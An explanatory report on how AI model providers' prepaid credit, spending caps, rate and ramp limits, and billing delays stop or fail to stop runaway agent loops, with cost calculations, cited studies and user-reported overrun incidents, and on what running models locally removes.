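# How providers' spending, rate and abuse limits stop runaway AI agents, and what running models locally removes

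## What is a runaway agent, and why can its model provider stop it?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model chooses, and feeds the results back to it. People use agents to write and test software, search the web, and do other jobs that take many steps. The model often runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that answers requests over a network and charges for them. Providers cap how much an account may spend and how fast it may send requests, and they can suspend an account. As a side effect, one of these limits may cut off an agent that has gone wrong and keeps working to no purpose, even if nobody at the provider has noticed the problem.

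An owner can also run the model on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse the agent's requests. How much protection the owner loses depends on how well the provider's limits stopped runaway agents, and judging that requires looking at what an agent does from one step to the next.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes in detail how the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, works. When the user types a request, the harness, which is the software around the model that runs the loop, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, facts about the machine, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends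 the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

Codex sends the full history with every request, because OpenAI chose to keep each request independent of the ones before it. Models read and write that history in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and providers bill by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens.

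The harness, the files and most of the tools are on the user's machine, but the model runs on the provider's server. Each pass through the loop therefore includes a request to that server, with credentials that identify the account, and the harness has no next action to execute until the server responds. The server may return tokens or an error, such as HTTP 429, the code for a request refused because of a limit. So an agent on a hosted model needs the provider's permission for every step, though in practice an automatic check grants or refuses it.

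A provider can refuse an agent's next request to the model, but that doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to get agents into loops that waste resources. One monitoring task left behind two infinite shell loops, and a relay task left a scheduled job with no end date. These run on the computer without the model, so they would continue even if the provider refused every further request.

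Some developers publish their models' parameters for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. The harness hardly needs to change. Bolin mentions that Codex has a setting for the address it sends requests to, and that any server which implements the same interface will work. If the owner enters the address of a program on their own machine, the loop continues with the same tools and the same growing prompt. A local server can still crash or run out of memory, but no outside party has to agree to the next step, and the owner pays for electricity instead of paying a provider for each call.

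### Forms of runaway

A runaway agent is one that keeps acting after it has stopped serving its user's purpose, without anyone having intended harm. This excludes agents that someone has set to attack a target, and long runs that are still useful. Useful long runs are hard to distinguish from runaways from outside, because step 400 of a large code migration and step 400 of a futile retry loop may produce requests of the same size at the same pace. They differ in whether the user would still want the work done.

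The simplest kind of runaway agent retries endlessly. A step fails, the harness or the model tries it again, and it fails again for the same reason. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). It describes retry loops that cost a few cents an attempt and can reach thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan went looking for them.

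Two agents can also keep each other running, because each reply prompts the other to respond. The best-known figure comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A person who did not own the agents started the conversation as a test. The researchers later found that a user had intervened every few messages to make the agents write more, so the exchange was never a true infinite loop.

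Always-on assistants can run away less noticeably, without any component malfunctioning. Their harness sends a heartbeat, a scheduled call that wakes the agent to check whether there is anything to do. If the harness attaches the accumulated history to each heartbeat, then after some weeks the owner repeatedly pays for the model to process a very long prompt, even when there is nothing to do.

Some agents hand parts of their task to sub-agents. If the sub-agents are allowed to do the same, the number of agents can grow geometrically. With two sub-agents each, the tenth generation below the parent has 1,024 members. Khan files 11 incidents under delegation fan-out, a pattern in which several sub-agents draw on one budget at the same time and can together overshoot it. That count is uncertain, because two raters who independently sorted the catalogue by mechanism agreed only moderately (a Cohen's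 kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Loops that nothing bounds

Common agent frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, and some set a cap by default. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where these caps fail. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly steps with no effective stopping bound. Developers leave the cap out, set it to a useless value, or apply it to an inner loop while the outer loop has no limit.

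Their leading example comes from a project named bisheng. A function in it sends requests to a model from the provider Moonshot, in a loop that continues as long as the model's reply ends in a tool request. When the model requests a web search, the code appends the model's message and a tool message to the history, then sends the longer history to the model. One line that looks like an exit leaves only the inner loop over the individual tool calls. The outer loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, because the function has no maximum number of calls and no timeout.

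Other agents, Codex included, also rely on the model to end the loop, and this normally works. But the bisheng function has no bound, meaning a number N, fixed in advance, such that the loop stops within N passes whatever the model returns. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that the model ends the loop with the same probability p on each pass. The chance that the loop is still running after n passes is then (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05, fewer than one run in a hundred survives 100 passes, and nobody would notice a problem. At p = 0.001, about three runs in five are still going after 500. And p is least dependable when an agent is stuck, which is the situation that matters, because the agent's history then consists of the exchanges that led the model to request yet another tool call.

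Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find such loops by analysing an agent's source code without running it. The program translates code written for eight frameworks into one common form, maps which steps can lead to which, picks out the cycles that contain costly steps, and checks whether a cap limits each cycle. They applied it to 6,549 public repositories of agents written in Python. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Of these, 17 were unbounded retries, 16 were unbounded tool calling, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit, so the forms described above appear in code as well as in complaints. An assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, responds to an empty reply by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the history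 and calling the model again, with no limit on how many times it repeats this.

The scanner found faults in 47 of 6,549 projects, or about 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found seven more cases that the scanner had missed, and because it was not designed to catch agents whose lack of progress isn't visible in the source code. For example, it would miss an agent that tries a different useless action each time inside a loop with a high iteration limit. These faults could cause a runaway, but the researchers observed no runs, so some of the 68 loops may never have repeated more than a few times.

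### How the bill grows

Providers set one price for input tokens, the text the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, the text it writes. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which it markets for long-running agentic work. Input still usually makes up most of an agent's bill, because the harness resends the history with every call.

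Let the first prompt contain c0 tokens and let each step add g tokens to it, counting both the model's output and the result of the tool. Call number k then sends c0 + (k − 1)g input tokens, and the sum over n calls is

n·c0 + g·n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square. With c0 = 10,000, g = 1,000 and n = 500, the first term is 5 million tokens and the second almost 125 million, for a total of about 130 million. An agent that sent the same 10,000 tokens at every step would use only 5 million. At Opus 5.5's input price, the first agent would cost $519 and the second $20. The first agent would have cost only about $7 after 50 steps, but more than 70 times as much by step 500.

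Two techniques reduce this cost. The first is prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads on Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal price, and $5 per million to store new text for five minutes. If every call in the 500-step run can reuse the previous call's prompt from the cache, the input costs about $28 instead of $519. Bolin points out that with cache hits the computing work grows linearly instead of quadratically. The bill still has a quadratic term, because the customer pays for each cached token on each call, but that term is a twentieth of its original size. This is presumably why Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* describes cache reads as a large share of the cost of long-running agents.

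The other technique is compaction. Once the history passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which Codex now does automatically. Prompt length then grows between compactions and drops at each one, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Compaction also keeps the agent from filling the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, which would otherwise stop the agent by accident. Opus 5.5's window is a million tokens, so without compaction the agent in the calculation above would fill it after about 990 steps and get an error instead of continuing indefinitely.

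To compare limits and costs, this report uses an example loop in which an agent makes one model call a minute, each with 50,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The input stays the same size because the harness trims the history to that length or because the agent is sending heartbeats on a history that no longer changes. On Opus 5.5, each call costs $0.21, of which $0.20 is for input and $0.01 for output. At 1,440 calls a day, the loop costs about $302 a day without caching, or some $9,000 over thirty days. If all of the input came from the cache on every call, it would cost about $29 a day, and a real loop would cost somewhere between the two. The nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* used only slightly more tokens than the example loop uses in one minute.

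### A circuit breaker by accident

Software engineers have long used circuit breakers to cut off calls that should not continue. The article *Circuit Breaker* (2014), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing them. A programmer wraps a call to a remote service in code that counts failures. While the breaker is closed, calls go through as usual. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens, and every call returns an error immediately without reaching the service. In the article's example, the threshold is five timeouts, and any success resets the count to zero. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds, and the wait starts over if it fails. The variant in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* closes only after several successes in a row.

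Engineers designed the circuit breaker to protect a struggling service, and one placed around the model call would do little to stop a runaway agent. In most runaway loops, the model calls succeed. The server returns well-formed text every time, and the failure occurs later, in the parser, the test or the plan, so the breaker counts no failures. A provider's limits are also circuit breakers in the wider sense, because they cut off activity once a measured quantity passes a threshold. They measure dollars, requests or tokens, which are more relevant to a looping agent. But they have no equivalent of the half-open state, in which a breaker lets a few trial requests through before resuming normal service. When a new minute or month begins, the provider serves requests again without testing whether the agent has recovered.

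Providers introduced the limits mainly to prevent misuse and manage capacity, rather than to stop looping agents. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives those two reasons, and OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse, fair access for all customers, and the total load on the company's machines. Limits also protect revenue. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* explained in May 2026 that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. A flat monthly subscription price is not sustainable for long at that level of use. Anthropic responded by metering subscribers' use of outside agent software separately, in credits. Account suspension enforces the provider's rules on what customers may do.

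Providers' limits protect revenue, capacity and policy, and they stop a runaway agent only incidentally, when it trips one of them. Anthropic comes close to addressing runaway agents directly, since it says its limits are also meant to "reduce unintentional overspend" and lets customers set a lower spending limit of their own. But the server checks only the amount spent, so it can miss a stuck agent that spends slowly and refuse a useful agent in a busy month.

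## How does a spending limit stop an agent, and how late?

Every step an agent takes on a hosted model costs the customer money, so an agent that runs long enough will reach any fixed sum. The provider refuses further requests once the agent uses up the customer's prepaid credit, or reaches a monthly cap that the provider assigns or a hard spend limit that the customer sets. Providers also offer spend alerts, which send a message but don't block requests.

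### The four controls

With prepaid credit, each call reduces the customer's balance, and the provider refuses requests once the balance is gone. New OpenAI accounts use this system, with a minimum purchase of $5 and a default of $10, according to *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model.) Google's minimum is $10 and its maximum is $5,000, according to its *Billing* page. When a Google balance reaches zero, every program on that billing account loses access at once. At the example loop's price of $0.21 a call, $10 pays for 47 calls, which the loop makes in about 45 minutes.

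Providers also sort customers into tiers, largely by payment or usage history, and each tier has a monthly spending limit. Anthropic allows $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Its Custom tier has no monthly cap, and some new customers begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits. Google allows $250 in Tier 1, $2,000 in Tier 2, and $20,000 to $100,000 or more in Tier 3. In September 2026, OpenAI had five paid tiers, with limits from $100 to $200,000 a month. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that three new tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, replaced them on 6 October.

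A customer who wants a lower ceiling can set a hard spend limit. OpenAI and Anthropic accept one for the whole organization or for part of it (a project at OpenAI, a workspace at Anthropic), and Google accepts one for each project. Limits on a project or workspace are more useful against runaway agents. If an experimental agent has its own project with a $20 limit, the example loop can make about 95 calls, which takes a little over an hour and a half, and the company's other software keeps working. A limit on the whole organization stops everything, including services the company's customers depend on, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns. Companies therefore have a reason to set the organization's limit well above their normal spending, and a runaway agent can spend that margin too.

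A spend alert protects the customer only if someone reads it and then finds the agent responsible. At $12.60 an hour, the example loop would spend about $100 during an eight-hour night and about $780 between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

### What the agent receives

Once a customer reaches Anthropic's tier cap, the server responds to every request with HTTP 429, the same code it uses when requests arrive too fast. Rate-limit errors usually include a retry-after header giving the number of seconds to wait, but tier-cap errors never do. Retries fail until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The error does include a more specific code and the date access returns, but a harness that checks only for "429" will treat the cap as a temporary rate limit and keep retrying.

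Those retries never reach the model, so they add no tokens to the bill, but they keep the agent's process running. If the programmer set no maximum number of retries and nobody intervenes, the first retry after midnight on the first of the month succeeds, and the loop resumes with another $500 available. Over a year, the example loop would cost $6,000 on the Start tier, compared with about $110,000 without a cap.

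A limit that the customer sets is more likely to end the run. Anthropic then returns HTTP 400 (invalid request), and software libraries commonly retry a 429 but not a 400. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an exception, because its workspace limit can produce a 429 with a retry-after header. OpenAI returns a 429 at a hard spend limit, with an error code that shows whether the limit is the organization's or the project's. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists those codes alongside the ones for the tier limit and exhausted credit, and warns that retrying will not restore access in any of these cases. A harness therefore has to check the error code to determine that it should stop.

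### How long the example loop runs

Without caching, the example loop costs $302 a day and reaches Anthropic's $500 cap in just under 40 hours. A more realistic version reads 45,000 of each call's 50,000 input tokens from the cache. At Anthropic's cache price for Claude Opus 5.5, each call then costs $0.039 and the loop costs about $56 a day, so it takes nearly nine days to reach the cap. If the harness also stores the 5,000 new tokens in the cache on each call, the cost rises to about $63 a day and the loop reaches the cap in eight days.

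The table assumes that the loop starts at the beginning of a month and that the account has no other spending. Google's models have their own prices, so the Google rows apply to any loop that costs the same per day.

| Cap | Monthly amount | Reached at $302 a day | Reached at $56 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Tier 1 | $250 | 20 hours | 4.5 days |
| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 1.7 days | 8.9 days |
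| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 3.3 days | 17.8 days |
| Google, Tier 2 | $2,000 | 6.6 days | never |
| Google, Tier 3 | $20,000 or more | never | never |
| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | never | never |

"Never" means that the month ends, and the count returns to zero, before the loop reaches the cap. It would take 23 uncached loops running all month to reach the Scale cap. The provider's default caps therefore protect the largest customers least, and Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly cap. A large customer may also find the loop harder to notice, because $9,000 a month is only 6 percent of a $150,000 bill. However, such a customer can set tighter limits of its own and probably has staff who watch costs.

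A spending cap is also less effective at stopping an agent that runs on a cheap model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of this length. The example loop would cost about $7.56 a day on it, or $227 in thirty days, and would never reach even the Start cap. The customer spends less, but a dollar cap allows more actions when each one costs less, and an agent that sends a foolish email every minute sends just as many on a cheap model.

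When the loop starts also matters, because the spending count resets each month. If the uncached loop starts 39 hours before the end of the month on an otherwise unused Start account, it spends about $491 before the reset and another $500 before the first refusal. The total is almost twice the nominal cap, spent over more than three days. Other spending on the account makes the refusal come sooner.

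### Automatic top-up and automatic promotion

A prepaid balance stops an agent only if nobody refills it, and both OpenAI and Google offer to refill it automatically. OpenAI turns this on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, though the customer can turn it off before confirming the purchase. Google makes it optional but recommends it because an empty balance interrupts service. In Google's example, the system adds $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. With those settings, the uncached example loop would trigger a $100 purchase about every eight hours until the card failed or another limit stopped the loop.

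Both companies let the customer set a monthly cap on automatic credit purchases. OpenAI points out that this does not limit usage. An account with $200 of credit and a $50 monthly cap on automatic purchases can still spend $250. Manual purchases don't count toward the cap, so someone who sees an empty balance and buys more credit without checking why it ran out will restart the agent.

Payments can also raise the tier cap. OpenAI's five-tier system moved customers up automatically as they spent more, and the payment needed for each tier was smaller than the monthly limit of the tier below:

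- Tier 1 allowed $100 a month, and $50 in payments qualified a customer for Tier 2.
- Tier 2 allowed $500, and Tier 3 required $100 in payments.
- Tier 3 allowed $1,000, and Tier 4 required $250.
- Tier 4 allowed $5,000, and Tier 5, with its limit of $200,000, required $1,000.

Under those conditions, a loop funded by automatic top-up could have qualified for each higher tier before reaching its current tier's limit. After $1,000 in payments, which the example loop would reach in a little over three days, only the $200,000 limit would have remained. This is an inference from the published conditions, not a recorded incident. OpenAI says the three tiers that replaced these also upgrade automatically as credit purchases accumulate.

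Google also requires a waiting period before an account moves up a tier. Tier 2 requires $100 in payments and three days since the first successful payment, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and thirty days. A new account would hit the $250 cap within a day and have to wait, but on an account more than a month old, the loop could move up on its payments alone. Anthropic also promotes customers automatically, but it does so based on usage history and account standing and publishes no payment thresholds.

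### The delay between use and billing

The times above assume that the provider always knows exactly how much the customer has spent. In practice, the provider answers a request first and adds its cost to the total some time later. The agent keeps working during that delay, so it exceeds the limit by roughly its rate of spending multiplied by the delay.

When Google introduced project spend caps on 16 March 2026, Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, gave the delay as about ten minutes and made users responsible for whatever they spend during it. For the example loop that is about $2. For 40 copies of it running side by side, it is $84. Those 40 copies would also use up a $500 cap in an hour, so a delay that hardly matters for one slow agent becomes noticeable when an agent has started many others. (Limits on tokens per minute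 restrict how far this can go.)

OpenAI says that enforcement of a hard limit "is not instantaneous" and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit, but it does not give the delay in minutes. Its warning about prepaid credit is stronger: "Do not rely on the prepaid balance as an instantaneous spending cutoff." Usage during the delay can push the balance below zero, and OpenAI and Google both deduct the difference from the customer's next purchase. Collecting this debt is a commercial choice, and the provider Moonshot does not try to, according to *API Billing behaviour*, a thread on its forum.

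Customers have reported large overruns. On 24 April 2026, a software engineer posted *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum. The engineer had been running OpenClaw, an agent program, on a rented server. After the $5 of prepaid credit ran out, OpenAI's records showed more than 23 million further tokens and a debt of $563.88. The engineer also claimed that the server's logs showed OpenAI refusing requests with 429 errors during the same period. OpenAI's support staff reportedly replied that prepaid credit does not always stop usage immediately.

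The post gives only the customer's side and doesn't show which requests OpenAI served and which it refused. Some may have succeeded while others failed, or OpenAI may have recorded earlier usage late. If the figures are right, the overrun was more than a hundred times the credit. The example loop would need nearly two days to spend that much.

### The 92-hour job

Besides the ten-minute delay, Google's billing guide warns that long-running tasks, including agent sessions, may exceed a project's cap. In these sessions, the user's computer sends one request to start the job, and the provider's servers then run both the model and the agent's loop. Google gives no reason for the overruns, but they may happen because a check on incoming requests would have no later requests to refuse.

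In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes one such case. Deep Research Max is an agent that searches and reads on its own, then writes a report. Google released a preview of this version in April 2026. The user uploaded a document of about 65,000 tokens through AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and set a spend cap of €1. Half an hour later the job had failed, and the account showed no tokens used. The user raised the cap to €8 and tried again. According to the documentation, an answer should take 20 to 60 minutes. After 90 minutes there was another error and still no charge, so the user deleted the chat. The user made some changes and tried once more, but the job failed in the same way. The user then turned off the API key, the credential that programs use to reach the account, and gave up on the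 model.

Four days later, Google emailed to say it had paused the account's services because of spend caps. The account was €138 over its €8 cap and showed more than 26 million input tokens. The user concluded that at least the last job had continued on Google's servers for over 92 hours after reporting failure, perhaps reading the same document repeatedly. If that guess is right, 26 million tokens amount to about 400 readings, or one every 14 minutes.

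After a long exchange and a video call, Google's support staff agreed to refund part of the money. The user still had to pay about €18, on top of the €8 of credit already used. The staff said that managing an API is "a shared responsibility." The user objected that the cap had taken effect after four days instead of ten minutes. At an even rate over 92 hours, €138 is €1.50 an hour, so a ten-minute delay would have let through only about 25 cents. The overrun is easier to explain if the system recorded the cost only when the job ended, or didn't apply the cap to this kind of job.

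This is one user's account, and the user inferred the explanation of the loop from the bill. Two other people in the thread described similar trouble. One said that Deep Research jobs kept running indefinitely and that Google had billed for them, while a string of queries stayed marked as in progress. The thread doesn't show how often this happens, because users whose jobs ended normally had little reason to post. If the account is accurate, the user took the precautions a careful person would, but setting a low cap, checking the result, deleting the chat and disabling the key all failed to stop the job.

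Anthropic has a similar but narrower gap. A spend limit on an organization's default workspace may fail to count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's Managed Agents service. The organization-wide limit covers those sessions.

### How OpenAI's hard limit disappeared and returned

Customers have not always been able to set their own limit. In May 2024, OpenAI let customers set a monthly cap for each project. According to the settings page, which the programmer Willison (2024) quoted, "subsequent API requests will be rejected" once a project passes its cap. He welcomed the feature because he could now publish a demonstration without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

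Some customers found that OpenAI kept serving requests after they had passed their spending limits. In the forum thread *How monthly usage limit works?*, one customer reported almost $90 of usage on an account with an account-wide hard limit of $20, set to protect against mistakes and infinite loops. OpenAI had emailed to say it would reject further requests, but it was still serving requests days after the account passed the limit. Another participant had spent more than twice their limit.

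OpenAI later turned the limits into alerts. One customer noticed the change by chance and complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that OpenAI had told nobody. Another customer described in *Project limits not being respected* how they set a $1 budget on a test project and spent past it without interruption. This customer said OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits had become notifications and that the documentation was wrong. A participant in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quoted newer wording, according to which the budget "does not enforce a hard cap on spending." In October 2025, the Hacker News user ea016 wrote in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that OpenAI had removed the limits a few months before.

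OpenAI does not give its reasons in any of these threads. A participant in *I'd like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well* guessed that the reason was billing delay, since many requests would get through before the system registered their cost. That is plausible, because a "hard" limit that let extra spending through would draw complaints like those above. As a workaround, one customer planned to monitor spending with their own software and cut off a project's access to models when its spending passed a threshold. The advice in *How to set organization usage limits?* was to buy no more credit than one could afford to lose, and to expect that the balance might stay negative for hours before the cutoff.

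On 22 July 2026, OpenAI added hard spend limits for organizations and projects. A limit takes effect only if the customer enters an amount and also switches on "Enforce a hard limit." For about a year before that, OpenAI customers could not set an enforceable limit of their own to stop a runaway agent. The tier limit and the prepaid balance still applied, but the tier limit went as high as $200,000 a month, and automatic top-up could keep the balance from running out. Anyone who set a project cap in 2024 and kept relying on it may have had no cap, even if they never changed a setting.

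### What a monthly total cannot detect

Even a monthly limit that acts instantly does not show when a single agent run is responsible for the spending, according to Microsoft's article on TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of individual runs. A run here means one task, from its first model call to its last. In a retry loop, each call is cheap and looks normal, and a monthly cap adds these calls to everything else on the same key or team.

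A cap can cut off the example loop while it is running, because the loop never finishes and providers update their totals during the month. Microsoft's stronger claim, that a cap cannot stop a runaway because the total becomes known only after the run has finished, is wrong for that loop but right for a short, expensive run. The 500-step run in the previous section cost $519 for input alone, without caching. At ten seconds a step, it would be over in 83 minutes. On the Build tier, with less than $480 of other spending that month, it would finish with no requests refused. On an otherwise unused Start account, the provider would refuse roughly the last ten steps.

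How soon the limit stops an agent also depends on how much other work has already spent. The example loop runs for almost 40 hours if it starts with the full $500 available, but only an hour and a half if other work has already used $480.

Microsoft proposes a separate budget for each run, which the customer's own software counts and enforces. Microsoft is promoting its own system, but the accounting problem exists whether or not that system solves it. A customer can partly solve the problem with the provider's tools by giving each agent its own project and a low hard limit. The bill then shows which agent spent the money, but it doesn't separate that agent's runs, and a night of runaway spending draws on the same allowance as a month of useful work.

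## When does a rate limit stop an agent, and when does it only slow it?

A rate limit caps how fast an account may use a model. It rarely stops a runaway agent, though in principle it could do so within minutes, long before the monthly bill grows. Most rate limits apply to a single minute, and an agent that exceeds one usually has to wait only a few seconds before the provider serves it again. If the agent's software stops retrying before the provider accepts its requests again, the run ends; otherwise, the agent continues at a lower speed.

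### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The server keeps a counter for each account, called the bucket, and every request has to take units out of it. (Programmers call these units tokens too, but they aren't necessarily pieces of text. Under a limit on requests, each request takes one unit.) The bucket refills at a steady rate r and holds at most B units. If it holds b units now, then after t seconds without requests it holds

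min(B, b + r·t)

The server accepts a request that needs s units if the bucket holds at least s, and then subtracts s. Otherwise, it returns HTTP 429.

Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute, with a bucket that holds B = 60 units and refills at r = 1 unit per second. A program that has been idle sends 80 requests at once. The first 60 go through and the server refuses the other 20. Ten seconds later the bucket holds 10 units, so 10 of the refused requests can succeed if the program retries them. After a minute without requests the bucket is full again, and further idle time adds nothing. Anthropic warns that it might instead enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which is equivalent to a bucket that holds one unit. Only one of the 80 requests would then go through at first.

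The bucket's size limits how large a burst can be, but over a longer period only the refill rate matters. In this example, a program that sends one request a second can continue forever, because the algorithm doesn't cap the total number of requests.

### What Anthropic counts

For each model or group of models, Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. On the Start tier, an organization using Claude Opus 5.5 can send 4,000 requests and 2,000,000 input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. The example loop sends 50,000 input tokens a minute, which is 2.5 percent of the input allowance, and uses a far smaller share of the other two. Anthropic would therefore never refuse its requests for going too fast. Claude Fable 5.2 has a smaller allowance of 500,000 input tokens a minute, but the loop would still use only a tenth of it.

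These limits apply to the whole organization, and 40 copies of the loop would fit within the Opus 5.5 allowance. A single agent seldom comes close to them, because it has to wait for each response before it sends the next request, but an agent with a very long history can exceed them. At ten seconds a step and without caching, the 500-step run described earlier would pass 2,000,000 input tokens a minute at about step 325. The rate limit would slow it from then on, but would add only about eight minutes to the 83-minute run.

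With caching, the same run would never reach the limit. Anthropic doesn't count input tokens read from the cache, although it charges for them at a reduced price. Each step of the run adds about 1,000 new tokens, so six steps a minute would use 0.3 percent of the allowance. In Anthropic's example, an organization that reads 80 percent of its input from the cache can process 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. The exemption makes sense for managing capacity, since cached tokens take less computing work, but it means that the input limit restrains repetitive loops least, because an agent that keeps sending the same history benefits most from the cache.

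A customer can set lower rate limits for a workspace, and these may stop an agent entirely. Suppose the limit is 30,000 input tokens a minute and the server follows the textbook algorithm with a bucket of that size. The bucket can never hold enough for an uncached call of 50,000 tokens, however long the agent waits, so the example loop would fail on its first call. But if 45,000 of those tokens were cached, each call would take only 5,000 from the bucket and the loop would run normally.

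### Spending a cap at full speed

An account that uses its full allowance of uncached input and output on Opus 5.5 spends $16 a minute on the Start tier, half of it on input and half on output. It reaches the $500 spending cap in 31 minutes. The higher tiers raise the rate limits and the spending cap by different amounts:

| Tier | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Cost a minute | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
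|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 million | 400,000 | $16 | $500 | 31 minutes |
| Build | 5 million | 1 million | $40 | $1,000 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | 10 million | 2 million | $80 | $200,000 | 42 hours |

On Start and Build, the spending cap is tighter than the rate limits. Without the cap, the Start tier's rate limits would allow about $691,000 of spending in thirty days. On Scale, an account running at full speed takes almost two days to reach its spending cap, which gives staff time to notice but also lets the agents do a great deal.

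One agent is unlikely to spend money this fast. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, it takes 67 agents writing continuously to produce 400,000 tokens a minute. Spending can also exceed $16 a minute. If 95 percent of the input comes from the cache, the account can read 38 million cached tokens a minute on top of its 2 million new ones, which raises the cost to almost $24 a minute. The account then reaches the Start cap in 21 minutes.

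### Why ramp limits catch multiplying agents

Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which restricts how quickly an organization's use of a model can rise. The limit equals the organization's highest use in any recent minute plus a fixed step, and it never falls below a starting amount. An organization that exceeds it gets a 429 error, even if it is well below its ordinary rate limits. The ramp limit rises with successful use until it reaches the ordinary limit, and falls after a quieter period. Anthropic applies it separately to input and output, and again doesn't count tokens read from the cache.

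The starting amount and the step vary by model, so this example uses invented values of 200,000 input tokens a minute for the starting amount and 100,000 for the step. An agent that uses 50,000 uncached tokens a minute launches a copy of itself, and the number of agents then doubles every minute. In the third minute, four agents use 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic still allows. In the fourth, eight agents try to use 400,000, but the ramp limit is 300,000, so Anthropic refuses some of their requests. With only the ordinary limit of 2 million, Anthropic would first refuse requests in the seventh minute, when there would be 64 agents.

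A fleet that doubles every minute adds as many agents each minute as it already had, so its growth eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the increase per minute. The example loop runs at a steady rate after its first minute, so the ramp limit does nothing to stop it, even if it runs for a year.

The rising limit doesn't stop the growing fleet either. In this example it rises by 100,000 tokens each minute, enough for two more agents, and reaches the ordinary limit after 17 minutes. The owner gets some extra time and an early error that may lead someone to investigate. The protection is weaker if every sub-agent starts with the same long instructions, because the provider can then read most of each prompt from the cache.

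OpenAI has a comparable limit, which returns a 429 error with the code "slow_down." As a rule of thumb, traffic above 1 million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace traffic doubles in about 26 minutes, so a fleet of agents that doubles every hour could keep growing without being refused until it reached the ordinary limits.

Both companies' ramp limits can also block legitimate work. A scheduled job that launches 50 useful agents at nine o'clock looks the same as a sudden burst of useless ones, and Anthropic advises customers to start such jobs slowly.

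### What happens after a refusal

Most client software waits after a 429 error and then tries again. If the response has no retry-after header to set the delay, the software usually uses exponential backoff, which increases the delay after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8. OpenAI recommends adding a small random delay so that many programs don't retry at the same moment.

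A per-minute limit only slows a looping agent. On the Start tier, the input bucket for Opus 5.5 refills at about 33,000 tokens a second, so an empty bucket has enough for a 50,000-token call after 1.5 seconds if nothing else is using the account. An agent with ordinary backoff would get through on its first or second retry. The harness handles the refusal without adding it to the history, so the model's next call is the same as it would have been without the limit.

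The limit can still end a run if refusals continue for long enough. Anthropic's Claude Code retries a temporary 429 error up to ten times, then shows the user an error. If nobody is at the keyboard, the agent stays idle. A run is most likely to end this way when many other programs are using the same allowance, so the outcome depends more on how busy the account is than on what the agent is doing.

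A harness without backoff can get into a second loop, resending requests that the provider keeps refusing. OpenAI counts failed requests toward the per-minute limit, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that constantly resending a request can prolong the problem. Retries can also multiply. If a client library makes three attempts per call and the harness repeats the call five times, one agent step can produce 15 requests. The agent gets no useful work done, but it may use up the request allowance that the owner's other programs need.

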